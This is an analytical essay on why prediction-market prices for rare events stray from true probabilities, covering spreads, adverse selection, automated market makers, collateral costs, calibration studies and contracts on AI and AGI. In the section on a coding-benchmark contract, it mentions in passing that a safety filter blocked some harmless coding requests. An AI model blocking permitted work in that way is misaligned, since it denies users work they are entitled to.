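The last trade price is what two people agreed to at some point in the past. It is probably too low if alarming news has come out since then, and too high if the news was reassuring. If an event has a deadline, its probability also tends to fall as time passes without it happening. For example, an event with a 6% chance of happening within a year, with the risk spread evenly, has only about a 3% chance left if it hasn't happened after six months. A contract that last traded at 6 cents at the start of the year would then show about twice the current probability.

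Even without any news, the last price can jump between the bid and the ask. In the order book above, an impatient buyer would trade at 7 cents and an impatient seller at 3 cents. If one traded right after the other, the apparent probability would more than double or fall by more than half, depending on who traded last.

Even an hour-old price can be misleading. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) expected trading on Kalshi to cost more in contracts about a single person or company than in contracts about the wider economy. They found no clear difference when they compared each trade with the midpoint recorded at the start of the same hour, which could be up to an hour old. When they kept only trades within five minutes of the recorded quote, trading cost 0.73 cents more per contract in the markets about a single person or company. The shorter window also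 left fewer markets in the sample, but the comparison suggests that an hour was long enough to hide the difference.

Position limits are a separate obstacle because they cap how much one trader can earn by correcting an error. Suppose an exchange allows each person to stake at most $25,000, and a Yes contract costs 5 cents. If the true chance is 9%, an informed trader can buy 500,000 Yes contracts and expect to gain $20,000. If the true chance is 1%, the same trader can buy only about 26,300 No contracts at 95 cents, for an expected gain of about $1,050. The price is wrong by 4 cents in both cases, but correcting the price that is too low is 19 times as profitable. If finding the true chance takes a month of research, traders will look for underpriced contracts on disasters and ignore overpriced ones.

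A limit on the number of contracts, rather than on the stake, wouldn't have this effect. Exchanges can also exempt some traders from their limits. Bartlett and O'Hara mention that Kalshi adjusts its position limits for designated market makers, firms that promise to keep offering both to buy and to sell.

### Trading against people who know more

A market maker offers to buy and sell at the same time and hopes to earn the spread between the two prices. But the traders who accept these offers may know something the maker doesn't, a problem economists call adverse selection. A maker who sells Yes at 7 cents to a buyer who knows the event will happen loses 93 cents. Makers respond by widening the spread, so that their earnings from ordinary traders cover their losses to informed ones.

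A simple version of the standard model, which goes back to Glosten and Milgrom (1985), shows how informed traders affect the price of a rare event. Suppose the event has a 5% chance, half of the traders know the outcome, and the other half buy and sell at random. Out of 1,000 traders, on average 25 know that the event will happen and buy Yes, 475 know that it won't and sell, 250 buy at random, and 250 sell at random. The event happens for the 25 informed buyers and for 5% of the 250 random buyers, which is 37.5 out of 275, or 13.6%. The market maker must therefore charge 13.6 cents to break even. The same reasoning gives a bid of 1.7 cents.

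| Share of traders who know the outcome | Bid | Ask | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 cents | 5.0 cents | 5.0 cents |
| 10% | 4.1 cents | 6.0 cents | 5.1 cents |
| 30% | 2.8 cents | 8.9 cents | 5.8 cents |
| 50% | 1.7 cents | 13.6 cents | 7.7 cents |

The event has become no more likely, but the midpoint rises by more than half because the bid cannot fall below zero, while the ask has plenty of room to rise. A website that shows the midpoint would therefore report a higher probability just because market makers had become more worried about insiders.

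Informed trading is more common on some subjects than others. In single-name markets, such as those on a company's deliveries or announcements or a celebrity's plans, a few people may know the answer, while hardly anyone does in broad-based markets, such as those on inflation or share indexes. Bartlett and O'Hara studied 41.6 million trades on Kalshi and measured how much the price moved with net buying over five-minute periods. After adjusting for trading volume and the price level, they found that net purchases of 1,000 contracts moved the price about one cent more in single-name markets than in broad-based ones. The moves were almost entirely permanent in both groups, which suggests they reflected information rather than a temporary shortage of offers.

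One of their examples is a market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. According to press reports they cite, students who had heard about the family's plans from a relative bought No, and the price of Yes fell from about 70 cents to 30. Bezos didn't attend. The insiders made the price more accurate in this case, at the expense of the traders who took the other side of their bets.

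The spread alone can't protect makers from such losses. It averages about 3 cents on each side of the midpoint. Bartlett and O'Hara calculate that, at a price of 50 cents, this would cover the losses only if at most 6% of the people accepting the offers were informed. Yet makers earned 1.91 cents per contract in single-name markets, compared with 0.82 cents in broad-based ones. Other traders paid too much for Yes, especially in the single-name markets, and this made up for what makers lost to insiders. A narrow spread is therefore weak evidence that a price is right, since the overpayment that distorts the price also keeps makers in business.

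This arrangement can fail. In another Kalshi market, traders bet on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call. When an executive said "Warner Brothers", the Yes price rose sharply, and traders who had read the rules closely bought No for the next 40 minutes. Makers lost $85,407 during the call. A maker who expects such trading has good reason to post small offers or none. Some of the largest share-trading firms stayed away from Kalshi during the study period, partly because they could not hedge their positions. The exchange has said that big institutional makers account for only about 5% of matched bids.

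### A market maker that never leaves

Instead of relying on people to post offers, an exchange can use an automated market maker. The best-known design is the logarithmic market scoring rule, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson. The program keeps track of how many Yes contracts (y) and No contracts (n) it has sold, and calculates

C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

A buyer pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. For a very small purchase, the price per Yes contract is e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)), which is always between $0 and $1. The sponsor chooses the liquidity parameter b, which determines how many contracts it takes to move the price.

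When somebody buys only Yes, n stays the same, and the formula for the cost of moving the price from p₀ to p₁ becomes

b ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)).

At b = 1,000, raising the price from 1% to 5% costs 1,000 × ln(0.99/0.95), or about $41. The buyer receives about 1,650 contracts at an average of 2.5 cents each. If the true chance is 5%, these are worth $83 on average, about twice what the buyer paid.

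Moving the price back down takes far more capital. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% has to buy the same number of No contracts, which costs b ln(0.05/0.01), or about $1,609. The expected gain is only $25, or 1.5% of the stake. If the contract has two years to run and the program pays no interest, the same money would earn $131 in a bank at 4% a year. One enthusiast with $41 could therefore set the price at 5%, and a better-informed trader would have no financial reason to change it.

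A larger b makes the price harder to move, but it costs the sponsor more. If the program starts at p₀ and the event happens, the sponsor can lose up to b ln(1/p₀). At b = 1,000 and a starting price of 1%, that is $4,605. For a move from 1% to 5% to cost a trader $1 million, b would have to be about $24 million, and the sponsor could lose up to about $112 million. Dalen notes that such programs are expected to lose money in proportion to the liquidity they offer, unless someone subsidises them. The loss pays informed traders to reveal what they know, so the sponsor needs to decide in advance how much that information is worth.

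### Whether subsidies and interest are enough

Exchanges with order books can pay people to post offers. Polymarket samples each order book once a minute and rewards orders for being large and close to the midpoint. If orders must be within 3 cents of the midpoint to qualify, an order 1 cent away earns four times as much per contract as one 2 cents away. When the midpoint is below 10 or above 90 cents, traders earn the reward only if they quote on both sides. This rule is useful for rare events, where many people would otherwise bid a cent or two for Yes and nobody would offer to sell it.

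However, the scoring measures distance in cents, which is a poor measure of precision for cheap contracts. Quotes of 49 and 51 cents score the same as quotes of 1 and 3 cents, although the second pair leaves the probability uncertain by a factor of three. The incentive payments are also limited. Polymarket US caps one of its incentive pools at $250,000 a week across all the contracts it covers. Bartlett and O'Hara describe Kalshi's open programme as a small fixed daily pool on selected markets.

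Rewards can also produce trading that contains no information. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that the regulator expects exchanges to check for traders who exploit rewards, for example through wash trading, in which the same person is behind both sides of a trade. The spread, depth and price impact are therefore better evidence of a market's liquidity than high volume. Genuine subsidised offers make trading cheaper, but whoever posts them still has to choose the midpoint, and a subsidy for tight quotes doesn't pay for research into the chance of a rare event.

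Paying interest on collateral addresses a different obstacle and, for long contracts, probably does more good per dollar. It is also common elsewhere. CME Group's *Cash Interest Rates and Non-Cash Collateral Fees* shows that the futures exchange pays the Federal Reserve's rate on bank reserves, minus a quarter of a percentage point, on customers' cash collateral. With the same discount, an exchange would pay 3.75% when the reserve rate was 4%, and the two-year price range for a 1% event would narrow to 1.0–1.5 cents.

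Exchanges can also require less collateral. Kalshi does this when someone bets against several outcomes of which at most one can happen. In its example, two No contracts cost $1.30 together, but at least one is certain to pay $1, so the exchange takes only 30 cents. This doesn't reduce the collateral for a single contract on a rare event. Margin trading, in which traders put up only part of their possible loss, would go further. Bloomberg's *Kalshi Secures License to Offer Margin Trading to Pros* (2026) reported in March that a Kalshi affiliate had obtained a licence for it, but that the CFTC still had to approve trading without full collateral. Rare events are awkward for margin trading because the price can jump from 5 cents to $1 in a minute. If the sellers of Yes had put up only 20 cents per contract, someone else would have to cover the remaining 75 cents of their loss.

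Suppose the order book at the start of this section, with a bid of 3 cents and an ask of 7, is for a two-year contract on Kalshi. With 3.5% interest on the exchange, 4% available elsewhere and a fee from the general formula, a risk-neutral trader would buy Yes only if the chance were above 7.5%, and No only if it were below 1.9%. The 5-cent midpoint is therefore compatible with any probability between the two. Without interest on the exchange, the range would be 0 to 8.1%, because buying No would never be worthwhile.

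No standard correction can reduce this range to a single number. Locked capital and capped stakes can leave prices too high, a flat fee in Whelan's model makes them too low, and a price from an old trade can be wrong in either direction. Subtracting 2 cents from every 5-cent price would make some estimates more accurate and others less accurate. Only changing the conditions of trade or getting evidence from outside the market can narrow the range.

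Shorter contracts don't prevent this overpricing, because the probability shrinks along with the time money is tied up. An event with a 1% chance over two years has a chance of about 0.04% in any one month. With 4% interest elsewhere and none on the exchange, a one-month contract could stay as high as 0.37 cents, almost nine times the true probability and about the same multiple as for the two-year contract. On an exchange with a one-cent minimum, neither 0.04 nor 0.37 cents could appear as a price.

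## How often events happen at the prices markets gave them

Risk premiums, disagreement, fees and locked capital can push a price in different directions, so researchers can't tell from theory how far a typical price is from the true probability. But they can check calibration by comparing the past prices of settled contracts with how often the events happened.

### Losses on cheap contracts

Whelan and colleagues did this for 46,282 Kalshi contracts on 12,403 events, from the exchange's opening in 2021 to April 2025. They left out contracts that were open for less than a day, attracted less than $1,000 in trading or ended with a bid-ask spread above 20 cents. For each remaining contract, they recorded the final price and any prices at 24-hour intervals over the previous ten days. Traders staked a median of $8,982 per contract, counting both sides.

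Events with higher prices happened more often, but cheap contracts won less often than their prices implied, and expensive ones won more often. This pattern is called the favourite-longshot bias, and researchers have documented it at racetracks since at least 1949. Contracts bought for 10 cents or less lost more than 60% on average after fees, while those bought for more than 50 cents earned a small profit.

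Whelan and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the results. It gives the average profit on a Yes contract, in cents and before fees, as

−1.736 + 0.034 × price.

A 5-cent contract therefore lost about 1.6 cents on average, about a third of its price, so it paid out about 3.4% of the time. The line gives almost exactly 50% for a 50-cent contract and 96.5% for a 95-cent one. At 1 cent it implies a chance of −0.7%, so it can't describe the cheapest contracts. Kalshi's one-cent minimum price probably explains some of the losses on those contracts.

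Whelan and colleagues divided the contracts into fifths by trading volume and found the bias in every fifth. Their estimates imply that a 5-cent closing price meant a 2.8% chance in the least traded fifth and 3.5% in the most traded. They also saw some sign that the bias was weakening, because the line for 2025 was flatter than in most earlier years. But at 5 cents, the 2025 line gives a 3.3% chance, slightly further from the price than in any earlier year.

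### Makers and takers

Kalshi's records show who posted the offer in each trade (the maker) and who accepted it (the taker). Makers lost 9.6% on the average contract and takers lost 31.5%.

Whelan and colleagues explain this difference with a model in which people choose their role according to their beliefs. Suppose the best offer to sell Yes is 6 cents and the best bid is 4 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 12% can buy immediately for 6 cents plus a fee of about 0.4 cents, for an expected gain of 5.6 cents. Posting a bid at 4 cents would have an expected gain of 8 cents if somebody accepted it. If that happens only 60% of the time, the bid is worth 4.8 cents, so the trader does better by buying immediately. For someone who puts the chance at 8%, buying immediately is worth 1.6 cents and posting a bid 2.4 cents. Buying immediately is the better choice only for traders who put the chance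 above 10%, so takers have more extreme beliefs and pay higher prices.

This doesn't explain why makers also lost money on cheap contracts. If beliefs were right on average, makers would profit from the takers' errors, and their percentage gains would be largest on the cheapest contracts. Whelan and colleagues found that the model fits only if people overestimate small probabilities. In their preferred version, the average belief lies 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%. They call this bias modest, but while it raises the average belief only to 40.9% for a 40% event, it raises it to 5.4% for a 1% event.

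The model is least convincing for very unlikely events. It assumes that traders' beliefs have the same spread whatever the true probability, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. For a 1% event, that implies that nearly a third of traders think the probability is negative. Whelan and colleagues say that such impossible beliefs are uncommon and have little influence on their results. That may be true for the data as a whole, but it seems doubtful for the rarest events.

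### How the error varies with subject and time

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* used a much larger record, 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. It describes calibration with two numbers, a and b:

log odds of the event = a + b × log odds implied by the price.

A 10-cent price implies odds of 10 to 90, or 1/9. Prices are calibrated if a is 0 and b is 1. If b is above 1, cheap contracts cost too much and expensive ones too little. If b is below 1, prices are too close to $0 or $1. The table gives the study's values of b for Kalshi and the chance that each implies for a 10-cent contract if a is 0.

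| Subject | b in the final hour | Chance at 10 cents | b more than a month ahead | Chance at 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 5.0% | 1.73 | 2.2% |
| Sports | 1.10 | 8.2% | 1.74 | 2.1% |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 10.2% | 1.36 | 4.8% |
| Finance | 0.96 | 10.8% | 1.20 | 6.7% |
| Weather | 0.69 | 18.0% | 1.37 | 4.7% |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 14.4% | 0.96 | 10.8% |

These chances are approximate because a wasn't always close to 0. But the differences between subjects were also large in a check that didn't rely on the formula. At a price of 75 cents, political events happened about 89% of the time and weather events about 69%.

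Cheap contracts were generally more overpriced the further they were from settlement. Whelan and colleagues cite Page and Clemen (2013), who found a similar pattern on InTrade, an exchange that no longer operates. Well over ten days before a contract closed, long shots there cost too much and favourites too little, but near the closing date prices showed no significant bias. Page and Clemen attributed the early bias to the wait for the payout. The wait can't fully explain the bias on Kalshi, where Whelan and colleagues found it even in final prices. A 2019 study of the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, found no such bias.

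The error can also move from one end of the price range to the other as settlement approaches. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied contracts on each day's highest temperature. Long shots were overpriced mainly when settlement was far off, but in the last 1 to 12 hours favourites were overpriced by almost ten times as much. This fits the low value of b for weather in the table, which *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* tentatively attributes to traders overreacting to the latest forecast.

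Sports prices have been well calibrated before games and during most of each game. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) found that Kalshi's last prices before 1,421 games were close to how often the outcomes happened, though few of those prices were near $0 or $1. Moshrefi's *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) examined 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and hockey games. Prices between four hours and 30 minutes before the market closed were almost perfectly calibrated, but in the last ten minutes before it closed, hockey contracts priced between 10 and 40 cents almost never won.

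Moshrefi suggests that people who had bet on the losing team were overpaying for contracts on the leading team, as a kind of insurance. But that would make the leading team's contracts too expensive, and in the data they were too cheap. The result may be partly due to the study counting time back from the market's close, when the game ends. If a hockey team that is behind scores an equaliser, the game goes into overtime and ends later, so trades made just before the goal may no longer fall in the last ten minutes. Many comebacks would then be missing from that group, although traders could not have known at the time when the game would end. Contracts that close as soon as an event happens create the same problem for any study that sorts prices by the time left.

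Moshrefi also looked at combined bets, or parlays, which pay only if every chosen team wins. If the games are independent, the fair price is the product of the individual prices. For bets on two to four games, the typical price was within 1% of that product, but it was 7% too high for eight games and 31% too high for eleven. A rare event that requires many separate things to happen could be overpriced in the same way, even if each part is priced correctly.

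Combined bets priced at 30 cents won only about 24% of the time. Moshrefi attributes this gap to a markup, but the average price was only about 3% above the product of the individual prices, which is too little to explain it. The sample covered 15 days, and many of the bets must have involved the same games, so a few surprising results could have caused much of the gap.

### Inflation, unemployment and interest rates

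Contracts on economic statistics can also be tested against professional forecasts of the same numbers. Diercks and colleagues compared the two on the day of each release. The median outcome implied by Kalshi's prices for US inflation missed the published figure by 0.063 percentage points on average, compared with 0.081 for Bloomberg's survey of economists. They found no clear difference for unemployment or for core inflation, which excludes food and energy.

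On the day before each Federal Reserve meeting, the interest-rate decision that Kalshi's prices made most likely was always the one the Fed took. Fed funds futures did significantly worse, but only because of one meeting in September 2024, when Kalshi's traders favoured the half-point cut that followed. About five months ahead, Kalshi's errors were similar to those of the New York Fed's survey. All these comparisons concern the middle of the distribution, so a market could do well in them and still be badly wrong about extreme outcomes.

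Diercks and colleagues also tested the whole distribution for signs of a risk premium. For each release, they calculated the total probability that prices implied for outcomes at or below the actual one. If prices implied a 20% chance that inflation would be 3.0% or less, and it was 3.0%, the result is 0.2. If prices equal real-world probabilities, these results should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about a tenth of them in each tenth of that range. If a premium exaggerates the chance of high inflation, actual inflation will fall in the lower part of the distribution too often, producing too many low results.

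Diercks and colleagues ran two versions of this uniformity test at two horizons, on the day of the release and 28 days earlier. For headline inflation and unemployment, all eight p-values were between 0.03 and 0.06, meaning that deviations at least that large would occur 3% to 6% of the time if the prices were right. For core inflation and interest rates, the p-values were between 0.20 and 0.62. Headline inflation and unemployment came in low more often than the prices implied. Diercks and colleagues read this as some evidence of risk premiums, though they consider the distributions fairly well calibrated overall.

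The rejections are borderline, and a risk premium isn't the only possible cause. Traders who were too worried about inflation would produce the same pattern. The test also provides little evidence about the tails, because an outcome with a 2% probability would occur perhaps once in a few dozen monthly releases.

Diercks and colleagues warn that prices for the most extreme outcomes are often out of date because those contracts rarely trade. When a contract doesn't trade on a given day, the researchers use its last price. They then build the distribution outwards from the most likely outcome, so that an old price in the tail can't distort the central forecast. The tail probability still depends on the old price.

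Angelini sorted inflation releases into three groups by the probability of a monthly rise above 0.4% that market prices implied a week before each release.

| Group | Releases | Average probability from prices | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 25 | 0.0% | 20.0% |
| Middle third | 24 | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| Highest third | 25 | 55.5% | 52.0% |

Prices had all but ruled out the high rise in 25 releases, but it happened in five of them. Using prices from an hour before the release, it happened in two of 26. This is the opposite of the favourite-longshot bias, in which unlikely events happen less often than their prices imply. The sample is small, and it counts headline and core inflation separately even though they often move together. The zero probabilities also can't be ordinary prices if the contracts had a one-cent minimum. They presumably arose when Angelini assembled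 the distributions from incomplete or old prices. Someone who looked only at the finished distribution would have seen a negligible risk.

### What causes the gap

Suppose 5-cent contracts pay out 3% of the time. Traders may value a dollar 1.7 times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't, they may overestimate its chance, or they may know the price is too high but not think correcting it is worth tying up their money. All three explanations fit the same payout rate, but the error in future prices depends on which is right. A risk premium could grow in a crisis, a mistake could shrink as traders gain experience, and the cost of tying up money would fall if the exchange started paying interest.

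Entertainment contracts, such as those on the Oscars, should carry almost no risk premium. Yet estimates from Whelan and colleagues imply that 5-cent entertainment contracts paid out only about 2.3% of the time, compared with 3.7% for financial ones. Most of the bias in entertainment prices must therefore have another cause, which could also affect prices in other subjects.

In *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) used 588 million Polymarket trades to look for causes of the bias. Buyers at prices below 10 cents lost money whether they were experienced or new, whether they posted offers or accepted them, and even in markets without fees. Their losses were no smaller where the exchange required less collateral for bets against several outcomes, which is evidence against a simple explanation based on locked capital.

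However, whether Polymarket showed the bias at all depended on how Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe averaged the results. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3% of the money spent, with a margin of error that ran from a loss of 47% to a gain of 8%. When each contract counted equally, the average loss was 6.3%. But when they combined all the contracts on the same event, so that an election with 20 candidates counted once instead of 20 times, the average became a gain of 4.1%. The average improved because events with many contracts, in some cases more than a hundred, had worse returns.

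The results also varied by subject. The average cheap contract lost 16% in politics and 21% in technology, but gained 2% in sports, too little to distinguish from zero. Categories within a subject can differ just as much. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, b ranged from 1.53 to 2.87 for contracts on the US Electoral College, depending on the horizon, and from 0.54 to 1.64 for those on the Trump administration. A single average for politics may therefore describe neither group well.

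### How many cases it takes

Narrower categories make the cases more alike but leave fewer of them. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a certain kind of event has a 1% or a 3% chance. The researcher accepts a 5% risk of rejecting 1% when it is right, and wants an 80% chance of rejecting it when the truth is 3%. These requirements correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, so the number of independent cases needed is

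n = (1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.84 × √(0.03 × 0.97))² / (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 290.

In 290 cases, about three events would happen if the chance were 1% and about nine if it were 3%. The formula is approximate, but a direct count gives a similar answer. A researcher who rejects 1% whenever seven or more events happen will be wrong about 3% of the time if the chance is 1%, and right about 77% of the time if it is 3%. Collecting 290 cases of a monthly statistic takes 24 years. Telling 0.1% from 0.3% takes about 2,900 cases.

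The cases have to be independent, and most trades are not. A thousand trades in one contract share a single outcome, and contracts on neighbouring inflation thresholds settle on the same figure. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* allowed for this by grouping trades by event, which made its margins of error roughly 50 times as wide. Since the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, the 58.7 million Kalshi trades in the analysis carried roughly as much information as 23,500 independent cases (58.7 million divided by 50 squared). The study divided the trades into 216 combinations of subject, horizon and trade size, which leaves an average of about 110 independent cases per combination, spread across all prices from 5 to 95 cents.

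### Correcting a price by its record

If political contracts priced at 70 cents have paid out 83% of the time, a forecaster can recalibrate by reading the next 70-cent price as an 83% probability. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* gives this example for a political contract a week before settlement, with b at 1.83 and a at 0. A risk premium that multiplied the odds by the same factor at every price would change a rather than b, so a full correction needs both numbers.

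In practice, recalibration has produced small gains. Qiu and Qiu found no statistically significant improvement in their weather forecasts. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, tested it on 6,150 markets from Manifold, a play-money prediction site. Users had created these markets about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. They succeeded 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied. A correction learned from earlier markets improved later forecasts by only 1.5%.

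The correction helped so little because the main problem was a lack of information. If one person at 60% is sure to succeed and another at 60% has already given up, recalibration might lower both to 55%, because everyone with the same price gets the same corrected forecast. Chen and colleagues found that much of the missing information came from the users themselves, who often traded on it late in the market.

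A correction can also go out of date. Whelan and colleagues suggest that the bias on Kalshi may have lasted partly because traders didn't know about it. If traders now respond to the published results by selling overpriced long shots, a forecaster who still applies the old correction will underestimate the long shots' chances.

For an event with no record, somebody has to decide which past contracts it resembles. With a at 0, a 5-cent contract more than a month from settlement implies a probability of 0.6% based on Kalshi's record for sports, 2.8% for finance and 5.6% for entertainment, an almost tenfold difference. The model in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* did badly at predicting calibration in a subject left out of the data, so forecasters can't tell from the price which correction to use.

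The corrections are even less reliable below 5 cents, where *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* excluded all trades from its main analysis. Extending its formula for politics more than a month ahead would turn a 1-cent price into a chance of about 0.04%. At the same price, the line from Whelan and colleagues gives a negative probability, which is impossible. In Angelini's inflation data, events with implied probabilities below 1% a week ahead happened a fifth of the time.

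## Contracts on AI capabilities and on catastrophe

Premise 4 was that the contract measures the event of interest and that the winner will get the money. Many contracts on AI don't meet the first condition, because they settle on a ranking or an announcement instead of on what AI systems can do. A contract on human extinction doesn't meet the second, because nobody would be left to collect.

### What people trade

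In 2026 Kalshi and Polymarket offered contracts on which company would have the best AI model, when a company would release its next one, and when a company would announce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Some of these contracts traded very little. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* had a total volume of $11,618 as of June, about six months before settlement. Only $1,530 of that was on Anthropic, the favourite at 67%.

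Release dates attracted more money. Contracts on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a volume of $342,392 in the 24 hours around its release (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5*). However, the main contract was already at about 95% before the release, so this trading added little information.

ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* reported a price of 12% for that Polymarket contract in early June, with $78,000 of trading and seven months left. Small trades could move the price. In May, the trade list for *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* showed someone buying about 15 Yes contracts at 12 cents and selling them at 11 cents soon after. After fees, the trader paid $1.88 and got back $1.61, and the last trade price fell by a cent.

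A more active market can still have wide spreads. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had a volume of $319,365 in November 2026, and its contracts run until the end of 2027. The bids below are calculated from the No prices.

| Valuation when Anthropic's shares start trading | Displayed probability | Bid for Yes | Ask for Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $1.25 trillion | 1.5% | 0.6 cents | 2.4 cents |
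| $1.50–1.75 trillion | 65.5% | 62.7 cents | 68.3 cents |
| $2.00–2.25 trillion | 7% | 3.2 cents | 11.1 cents |

The spread makes little difference to the forecast for the most likely outcome, but the ask is three and a half times the bid for a valuation of $2.00–2.25 trillion.

In a 2025 LessWrong post, *Proposal*, a Polymarket trader asked donors for $55,000 to improve liquidity in AI markets. This was enough to pay $30 a day in rewards for standing offers on each of ten markets for six months. Polymarket had about 25 AI markets at the time. It spent an average of $17,000 a day on rewards across the site, but only $5 a day on the market for whether AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The trader disclosed that higher rewards would benefit active traders, including themselves, and offered to stay out of the subsidised markets.

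Thirty dollars a day is $10,950 a year, enough to replace the interest lost on about $274,000 of collateral at 4%. The post argues that deeper markets would also attract skilled traders, who don't bother to research a price if they can earn only a few dollars by correcting it. It also predicts that market makers would face little risk, because the chance of an AI event a year away rarely changes much from day to day. That seems too optimistic for announcements, since anyone with a standing offer to sell Yes at 12 cents when OpenAI announces AGI would lose 88 cents per contract.

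*Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, from the forecasting group Sentinel, describes a much larger version with 100 AI questions, each with $1 million of liquidity. But its author thinks more targeted support for forecasting organisations would be a better use of $100 million.

### Forecasts without money

On Manifold, a play-money site, users can write questions on almost anything. The person who writes a question usually settles it too, so the result can depend on one person's judgement. Users can therefore ask about vague but important matters that a regulated exchange would struggle to settle, such as whether a company's safety plan worked.

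Metaculus isn't a market at all. Forecasters state probabilities, and the site combines them into a community forecast and awards points once the answer is known. Nobody buys or sells anything, so the forecast contains no risk premium and rich participants have no extra weight. The points depend on a logarithmic score. Someone who believes the chance is p and states q expects a score of

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

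which is highest when q equals p, so honesty gives the best average score.

But forecasters may care more about their rank than their average score. Suppose 100 people all believe an event has a 5% chance, and only first place counts. If they all say 5%, each has a 1% chance of winning the tie-break. Someone who says 30% instead will win whenever the event happens, which is 5% of the time. A tournament with many questions weakens this incentive, though a forecaster who is behind near the end still has a reason to gamble. Forecasters also have less incentive to work on long-term questions, because neglecting a question about 2040 loses them no points for years.

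Many of the forecasters are now AI systems. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot led the Metaculus Cup in August and that bots held five of the top ten places. In another Metaculus tournament that summer, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, could not distinguish from chance.

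In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complains that prediction markets and Metaculus cover few questions and that their results often depend on technicalities. An AI forecaster can answer almost any question without waiting for traders to take an interest. Alexander adds that researchers still need to learn how well AI forecasters handle less conventional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another.

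### What the contracts settle on

Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* reproduces the rules of a Kalshi contract. The contract pays Yes holders if any company, public or private, officially announces before a stated date that it has achieved AGI. In June 2026 the prices implied a 64% chance of such an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031.

The wording of the announcement matters. The company must explicitly state that it has "achieved", "attained", "reached" or "developed" AGI. If it calls the same system "AGI-level" or "near-AGI", the announcement doesn't count. Nor does a system that a company keeps secret, or one that it declines to call AGI for fear of regulation. On the other hand, a company with a weaker system might trigger the payout by exaggerating. The price therefore combines three unknowns:

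P(announcement) = P(AGI) × P(announcement if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(announcement if no AGI).

A price of 64 cents is consistent with a 20% chance of AGI if companies would announce it 80% of the time when it exists and 60% of the time when it doesn't (0.16 + 0.48). It is also consistent with an 80% chance if those rates are 75% and 20% (0.60 + 0.04).

Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* describes Kalshi's narrower contract, which names OpenAI as the source that verifies the outcome. The April price for an announcement before 2030 was 44%, well below the June price for any company. Much of that difference may reflect which companies are willing to use the term "AGI". Polymarket's version relies on several sources, and ClearMarket notes that the contract's rules provide no tie-break if they disagree.

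A benchmark score is more objective, but it creates other problems. One Kalshi contract asks which company will lead LiveBench's coding ranking at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was ahead with 85.99 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 83.94. The best bid for Anthropic was nearly 60 cents, while a panel of eight experts gave median chances of 35.0% to Anthropic and 36.7% to OpenAI.

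This contract depends on relative performance, so if every company's model became twice as capable at writing malicious software, the ranking and the price could stay the same. Safety measures can also change the price. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked some harmless coding requests, and some experts thought the 85.99 already reflected this. A stricter filter could therefore move Anthropic out of first place even if the underlying model were just as capable.

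The contract covers nine companies, and all nine Yes sides become worthless if a company outside the list wins. This is plausible because Abacus.AI, which wasn't on the list, was in fifth place. The panel put the chance of an unlisted winner at 9.5%, so by its estimate the nine prices should add up to about 90 cents. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu had no bids, so they had no usable price.

Contracts that mention danger may not measure it any better. In December 2024 Kalshi notified the CFTC of a contract on whether anyone would mention existential AI risk at a White House briefing. A reassuring remark could settle it as "yes" just as a warning could. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) turned a 6-cent price into a 94% chance that "the AI trade holds through December", without explaining what would count as a burst. If the contract required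 a 50% fall in some share price, for example, investors could lose 40% of their money without it counting as a burst.

### How forecasts of AI have done

Even when a contract measures a capability, its price depends on how well people can forecast AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

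| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% solved by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured in human working time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
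| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
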